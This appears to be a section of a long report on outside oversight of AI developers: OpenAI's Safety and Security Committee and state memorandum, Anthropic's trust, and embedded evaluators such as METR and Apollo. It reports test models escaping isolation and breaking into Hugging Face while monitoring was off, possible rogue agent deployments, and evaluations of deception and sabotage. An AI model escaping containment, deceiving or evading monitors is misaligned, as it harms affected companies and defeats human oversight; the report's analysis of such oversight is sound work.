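Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to create bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members who can be removed only for cause, and published reasons for every decision. The company would have to respond publicly to advice as well as to binding rulings. They also want standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

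The board's openness is probably the best argument for copying it. When the Oversight Board objects to something Meta has done, it publishes its reasons, and Meta has a deadline for replying to its recommendations. The public learned of the OpenAI council's objection to adult mode through a leak. Oversight Board members can also criticise Meta repeatedly without giving up their seats. An essay in Just Security calls the board "the only attempt so far at independent platform governance", but acknowledges that its origin in the company is a flaw.

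Critics can reply that Meta gets a lot of credit for giving up very little control. In its own report, Meta calls the board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight", but the company still writes the rules, ranks the posts and decides which products to launch. The board has acknowledged frustrations in its first five years, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. The board did not prevent Meta from suddenly weakening its rules in January 2025.

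The Oversight Board has published a lot of criticism of Meta and won some real changes, so "legitimacy laundering" is too harsh a description of it. But its binding power covers the kind of decision that matters least to Meta. An AI company could copy this design by letting outsiders overrule it on individual chatbot answers while keeping the decision to release the chatbot for itself.

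## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of an AI model. That power matters far more to the company and the public than the power of Meta's Oversight Board, which can make Meta restore a post but has no say over what Meta launches. However, the committee's members are OpenAI directors, they work in private, and most of what the public knows about their decisions comes from testimony in a lawsuit.

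### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had previously tried giving a safety board the right to approve releases. With Microsoft, then its main investor, it ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review models before release. In the spring of 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

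Campbell was testifying in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a separate episode. She said that Altman, the chief executive, had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Murati also runs a competitor now, but she was under oath. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. A governance expert told the court that directors could not accept such conduct, but according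 to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, the expert was assuming the lawyer's facts, so this opinion isn't evidence that Altman skipped the review.

Microsoft apparently didn't wait for an answer, and Murati heard that there was no need to ask for approval. Neither Campbell nor Murati described anyone overruling a refusal. An approval right does little good if a team can release a finished product without asking.

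### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, just after several leading safety researchers left. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety practices. Altman was one of its first members, but he stepped down that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

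The Safety and Security Committee is easy to confuse with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of employees. That group judges whether a model has crossed the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities.

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. OpenAI proposed to end that control but met resistance from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 the business instead became a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors.

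### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI agreed to conditions in return for the attorneys general not objecting. These are the ones that bear most on the committee, from the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' money or any other interest |
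| 9 | The committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions |
| 10 | The committee's chair is a Foundation director but not a company director, and may observe all meetings of the company's board of directors |
| 11 | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model is below the thresholds that would normally stop it |
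| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the Foundation's board |
| 17 | The company reports publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission |

Clause 8 is unusual because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' money against the public purpose. If OpenAI would lose money by delaying a model, the clause bars its directors from weighing that loss against a safety concern. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity". A director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves that mission, because the income pays for safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take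 the lead. Outsiders can't observe a director's reasons, so the clause would probably matter most in a court case where lawyers could read the minutes.

Clause 11 fills a gap in the Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds concern a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model could be well below every threshold and still deceive its users, and under the clause the committee could hold it back.

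Clause 9 is harder to assess because the approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and nobody outside OpenAI knew much about that practice. OpenAI has to give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it. Outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". For instance, they can't tell whether the committee had a say over the erotic chats that OpenAI's well-being council opposed.

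The Foundation may also be able to reduce the committee's authority. Under clause 11, the committee "will continue to have" this authority, but the Foundation only has to tell the attorney general before making "any material changes" to it. The attorney general could argue in court that a drastic cut would break the agreement, but has no explicit veto.

### Who can enforce the promises

California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. Delaware secured very similar conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

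Third parties probably can't sue under the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the two parties that signed it. A customer or employee who thought the company had ignored the committee would have to persuade a state official to act.

California's attorney general gets some regular information, because members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet twice a year and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a new mission for the company. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these changes, but not to examine a model or check what the Safety and Security Committee decided about it. INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate, was backed by a regulator that visited the same plants, whereas OpenAI's committee is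 backed by two offices of lawyers who depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026, and Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that the committee had formally delayed models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, Kolter said, its requests for more data before the final review had also ended up delaying the model. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back.

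Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee constrains OpenAI. He had a reason to make the committee sound effective, since OpenAI was defending its record, but he was under oath, and formal requests presumably leave written records. Even Not For Private Gain, which is largely critical of the restructuring, rates OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases.

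But Kolter's testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, when, for how long and why. Some or all of the delays may predate the restructuring, in which case they show how the committee worked before it had a contract. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee or that the delays did them little harm.

Those missing details matter a lot. Take the starting probability of 0.30 from the earlier examples, and suppose a committee that constrains its company would build up such a record with probability 0.60. If an ineffective committee would do so with probability 0.15, the testimony raises an outsider's estimate to 0.18 / 0.285 ≈ 0.63. But if the delays were a few days for paperwork, an ineffective committee might well have requested them too. With a probability of 0.40 for that, the estimate is only 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39. (All these figures are invented.)

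The testimony also shows that a committee can be active without the public knowing. The committee had made two formal requests, but outsiders saw no published refusal from September 2024 to May 2026 and might have concluded that it was idle. They might still think so if Musk had not sued.

### Part-time members and overlapping boards

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. The committee can presumably question them, but they work for the company whose releases it reviews. DeepMind's Independent Reviewers had no veto, but they could pay their own specialists.

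Clause 13 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's directors decide. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation may not have asked for them. The clause doesn't mention the committee, and campaigners sometimes overstate what OpenAI owes it. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published about a year after the restructuring, reads the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly.

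Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain raises this as a concern. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have been describing mainly who does the research, not who has the final decision. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can halt any release.

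Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the members named in September 2024 still serve, most of the committee's members are company directors. This has some advantages, since they know the business and can make sure the company carries out the committee's decisions. Clause 8 also gives them the same legal duty on safety in both roles. But it's hard for directors who have approved a sales plan at a company board meeting to disregard it when they meet as the committee.

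Some also have business ties to OpenAI. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten Foundation directors in the summer of 2026 had commercial links to the company or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. These ties make it harder for an outsider to rule out that someone has put money before safety, though they don't show that anyone has.

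### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account relies largely on OpenAI's later disclosures, there had been warnings for weeks. In May one team noticed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were communicating when they should have been isolated, but did not grasp the significance. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI paused the tests after an internal server crashed in early July, then resumed them within days. It learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after the company publicly reported the break-in.

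Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before July. Clause 10 gives Kolter the safety information that the company's directors receive, but that doesn't help if managers haven't told the directors either. In that case, even a completely independent committee could have had nothing to act on.

The committee's veto on releases also did not yet apply, because the models were still in testing. The committee could probably have ordered a stop to the tests, since its remit covers "model development and deployment" and it can require safety measures short of halting a release. But a release is a natural point for the committee to review a model, whereas a risky test may begin without anyone thinking to contact a director.

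For the committee to stop something dangerous, staff must notice the danger, someone must tell the committee, the members must recognise how serious it is, and the company must obey. The attorneys general negotiated mostly over the last step. With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 for the four steps, the committee succeeds 27% of the time. A perfect legal right would guarantee that the company obeyed, but would raise the success rate only to 34%. If the committee also had its own staff, and they raised the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, it would succeed 58% of the time.

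OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", published a technical report, and acknowledged that its monitoring of the models' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. It also paused some work on its most capable models and later disclosed other incidents. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, which is a normal job for a committee of directors. But if the investigation needs to establish what the committee itself knew, somebody else should probably handle that question. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view, according to a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

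A group of 15 states has since written to OpenAI to demand answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company. A year earlier, in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta had said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

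On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than the memorandum. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. If the claim about the subpoenas is right, even an official with a contractual right to regular meetings has trouble finding out what happened inside OpenAI.

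### Who stopped Astra?

OpenAI has delayed or cancelled valuable products since the break-in. On 7 August it said it would slow work on Astra, its next major model, because "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI released Astra within days.

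At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It was also more prone to deception than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

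Cancelling a flagship model weeks before release is the kind of costly signal that is credible in Spence's model. It's good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop a release, but not that the committee can. The public explanation came from an employee, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The committee may have refused to approve the model, staff may have withdrawn it because they expected a refusal, or executives may have made the decision themselves, embarrassed by the summer's events and facing several investigations. Whichever explanation is right, the cancellation gives outsiders some reassurance that OpenAI will be careful next month, but much less that the committee would hold firm against executives who were determined to launch.

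The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI released Astra models in early September without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had disputed a watchdog's claim that an earlier model broke the same California law. If the Midas Project is right, the committee either approved the release without insisting that the assessments be published or did not consider their publication part of its job.

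### Christiano joins, and a report is due

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He helped invent a standard method of training AI models with human feedback while working at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later founded an AI safety research group. He does not sit on the company's board, so he is the second Foundation-only director that clause 14 required.

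One could question OpenAI's compliance on a technicality. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director", which might mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025 had to give up their company seat. Delaware's version only requires two directors who don't serve on the company's board, and even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline.

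Christiano's expertise should help a committee that has to judge technical evidence from people who know more about it. But appointing a respected person is, by itself, weak evidence about OpenAI, and Christiano seems to agree. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The state's complaint against OpenAI quotes a sentence from the same statement and attributes that sentence to "current and former employees".

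The annual report under clause 17 would be an obvious place for OpenAI to publish verifiable information about the committee. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026, and there was no clear sign of one by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The clause sets no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that the report isn't late. The clause also requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, which OpenAI could do by describing medical research grants, without mentioning the committee.

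Not For Private Gain says the report should cover how the committee has used its powers, what staff and money it has, and what OpenAI told it about the summer's incidents. Some of this may have to stay confidential while the lawsuits continue. But OpenAI could publish the date the committee reviewed each major model, whether it asked for a delay, and how long any delay lasted, without revealing anything useful to a hacker or a competitor. A release with no review date would show that somebody had bypassed the committee, as Microsoft did with the Deployment Safety Board in India.

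## Anthropic's trust and the outside evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but outsiders seldom learn whether it has. Anthropic instead let a group of trustees pick some of its directors, and in 2026 it let outside researchers work in its offices and publish what they found, but neither group can stop a release.

### Trustees who choose directors

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and created a class of shares for it alone, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as five people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic explained when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee that existing trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. Investors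 therefore have no vote on who the trustees are. The Marine Stewardship Council's trustees choose their successors in much the same way.

Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one director at first and a majority of the board within four years. Its early choices included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trustees also advise the directors and executives, but products do not need their approval.

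On paper, choosing most of the directors is a bigger power than a veto, because directors can replace the chief executive. That power can still fail when staff and investors oppose the directors. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and allowed a large enough majority of its stockholders to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains seats. The company's first description of this rule left out the percentages. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a listed American company has to file its charter with the securities regulator, so outsiders should be able to look for the percentages in its filings.

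They would also need to know who holds the votes. Suppose the threshold were 75% (an invented figure). If the founders and staff held 30% of the votes, outside investors could not change the Trust without them. But if the founders and a few large investors together held 80%, they could change it whenever they agreed. A rule like this protects the trustees much better from impatient investors than from investors and management acting together.

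Even if the Trust works as its designers hoped, outsiders may not be able to tell. The trustees could pick a cautious director, whose hard questions in a private meeting lead the executives to postpone a model. The public would see only that the board had a new director and, some months later, that a model had been released, without knowing it was late. They would see much the same if the Trust had no effect.

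Anthropic's careful behaviour is also weak evidence that its trust works, because founders who worry about safety are the most likely to create such a trust and might have been careful without one. Removing a director, or appointing one whom the executives had openly opposed, would be stronger evidence that the trustees have real influence, but there is no public sign that they have done either.

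### Six people from METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside a company on these terms.

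Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model that was about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that the danger often depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, stands to gain work if companies agree, but the summer's events support its argument.

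On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. However, the company can require narrow redactions.

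Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that rule poorly because it earns money by helping its own clients use Claude.

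### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work for a year before it got desks there. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR published a review of that argument and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

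METR thought a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument covered only full automation and left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers.

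METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May there was more evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had therefore reached a conclusion that METR thought was right, but its reasoning was poor. This matters because a company that accepts weak arguments that a safe model is safe may accept the same arguments for a dangerous one.

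The review had some effect. METR published an updated version of it alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But that report was about a model Anthropic had already released.

METR's reports of 5 November were more uncomfortable for Anthropic. In its public Risk Report in August, the company had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR had read. There, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and said a higher figure, above twofold, was plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

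METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

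This is probably the best evidence so far that embedded access is worth having. No outsider could have noticed that the public report sounded more confident than the private one. But the public heard about a possible early warning sixteen weeks after the date of the models it concerned. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it. METR can disagree in public but can't make the company act as if the threshold had been crossed.

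### The evidence readers could not see

The second November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how fast the company's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

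METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

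A reader who had only these figures could reasonably settle on 1.4 or 1.9, or decline to choose. METR had seen much more, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason both commercially and for safety, since few people who worry about AI want every laboratory to learn the fastest one's methods. But the reason is hard to check, because the internal numbers a critic would need to test METR's conclusion would also help a rival.

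METR had an important protection in its right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked the right to disclose redactions, readers would have seen a thinner report and might have assumed that it had little evidence.

The amount of redaction seems to depend on the subject. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude models might sabotage Anthropic's work and found the company's redactions justified on balance. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not assess in the May review whether Anthropic was right to keep its evidence out of the report. METR began its November assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, and the company could redact any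 non-public information from it. Later reports may therefore show more.

Redaction makes the evaluator's independence matter more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously dangerous, and an evaluator then reports that the risk is low but can't show why. If the evaluator would say this about 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, the outsider's estimate should fall to 0.02 / 0.78, or about 3%. If friendship or the hope of future access led the evaluator to say it about 50% of dangerous models, the estimate should fall only to 0.10 / 0.86, or about 12%. If the outsider could see the evidence, they could check the reasoning and would rely less on the evaluator's independence. This doubt applies less to criticism of the company, since a friendly evaluator has little reason to invent it.

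One solution is to show the full report to someone with authority over the company. Mowshowitz, who credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation, suggests Congress ask to see the unredacted version. Anthropic's trustees would be another natural audience, since they can replace directors but need good information about what the company is doing, which METR has.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. This pilot looks much more restrictive than the promise, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported.

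| Assessor | What it examines | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation are | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
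| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, which can also reward cheating.)

Each organisation gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the most detailed account of the terms, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its team has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, some of OpenAI's internal tests, and the models' unedited written reasoning. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders will at least be able to see how its access was limited.

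The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so if Transluce had been studying them under this agreement, it could not have published its results. Such a ban is not generally necessary, since METR has published a short investigation of how the agents behaved in that incident.

OpenAI can also ask for redactions and delayed publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that hackers could exploit before the company fixes it. But OpenAI released Astra within days of announcing that the model had reached the company's highest cyber risk level, so a delay of even a few weeks can mean a warning comes out after the product.

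*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The agreement is stricter about conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off during a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip, but it also gives the company some control over what its employees can reveal.

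Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits publicly an essential part of the deal. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo has accepted less access than that, presumably because some is better than none and a good pilot might lead to more.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive its unredacted findings. Informing the committee could matter more than the public report, because the committee can halt a release but may otherwise know only what managers tell it. Transluce would be a source that doesn't report to Altman.

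OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules include disclosures and cool-off periods. The company also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts and must approve each person before the pilot begins. It has good security reasons to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but a company that can reject individual evaluators can also avoid the ones it finds difficult.

Goodfire's independence is the hardest to defend. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's researchers may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count a service to OpenAI's own engineers as outside assurance.

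### Friends, tokens and a door that can close

The harshest criticism of these arrangements, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), answered "No" to its title question before most of the evidence about the arrangements had appeared.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. These organisations draw on a small circle of people. Paul Christiano, for example, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, was one of Anthropic's first trustees and founded the research group from which METR split off in 2023.

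Gyges also thinks METR is far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees. METR had told the press that it had about 35 staff, not all of whom evaluate models. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That was enough to study one question in some depth, but far too little to follow everything the company does.

METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell use of their models. Anthropic supplied them for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. Gyges replies that these tokens can be worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute. The programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Still, METR doesn't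 look financially dependent on any one company's goodwill, since in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months.

The last objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access, is the least important to Gyges but may be the strongest, because METR has described how its need for access affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its private information. It contested redactions only when they seemed important enough. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that it did not design this pilot "to provide robust accountability".

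METR would probably not have published that list if it wanted to flatter its hosts. The companies also had no right to approve the final report, which said that their AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission. In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's account of its own threshold. Gyges's earlier prediction that METR could not be a meaningful check now looks too strong.

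But both times METR criticised a Risk Report's treatment of automated research, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR says that a model Anthropic wants to sell is too dangerous. METR would have the most reason to speak up in that case, but Anthropic would also have the most to gain from ending the arrangement.

OpenAI has similar influence over Transluce. They plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning the auditors at random and paying them from a central pool.

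### Would a bank examiner recognise this?

Amodei's proposal cites banking as a precedent, and Anthropic has compared METR's team to bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Their daily work may be similar, since both groups sit among the employees, read internal documents and ask awkward questions.

Bank examiners and METR's evaluators have very different powers. In the United States, federal law allows national bank examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers, and the bank can't make the examiners leave. METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and they can write about anything alarming they find.

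Some of the other differences weaken Anthropic's comparison less. Banks pay fees that fund their main federal regulator, so taking money from the industry doesn't by itself disqualify an examiner, as long as no bank can withhold its fee after a bad report. Friendships are a risk in banking too. The law reduces part of that risk by barring senior examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from working for a bank they oversaw.

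METR has one advantage over bank examiners because the public can read its conclusions. Examiners' reports are mostly secret, so depositors have to trust the regulator to act on them.

An overseer with legal power may not use it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR, by contrast, has said publicly what it thinks is wrong but can't require a remedy.

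Anthropic could narrow the gap without waiting for a law. Gyges notes that it could have signed an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers that go beyond the right to publish. A contract could, for example, run for a fixed number of years, bar the company from ending it early, and require the evaluator to send its unredacted findings to a government agency.

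## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Even a strong contract between Anthropic and METR would bind only Anthropic. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety rules for developers of the most capable models. By early December they had not announced a launch or published a charter, budget or list of directors. The plan is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, so outsiders can still compare the two.

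### How the plan lost its federal overseer

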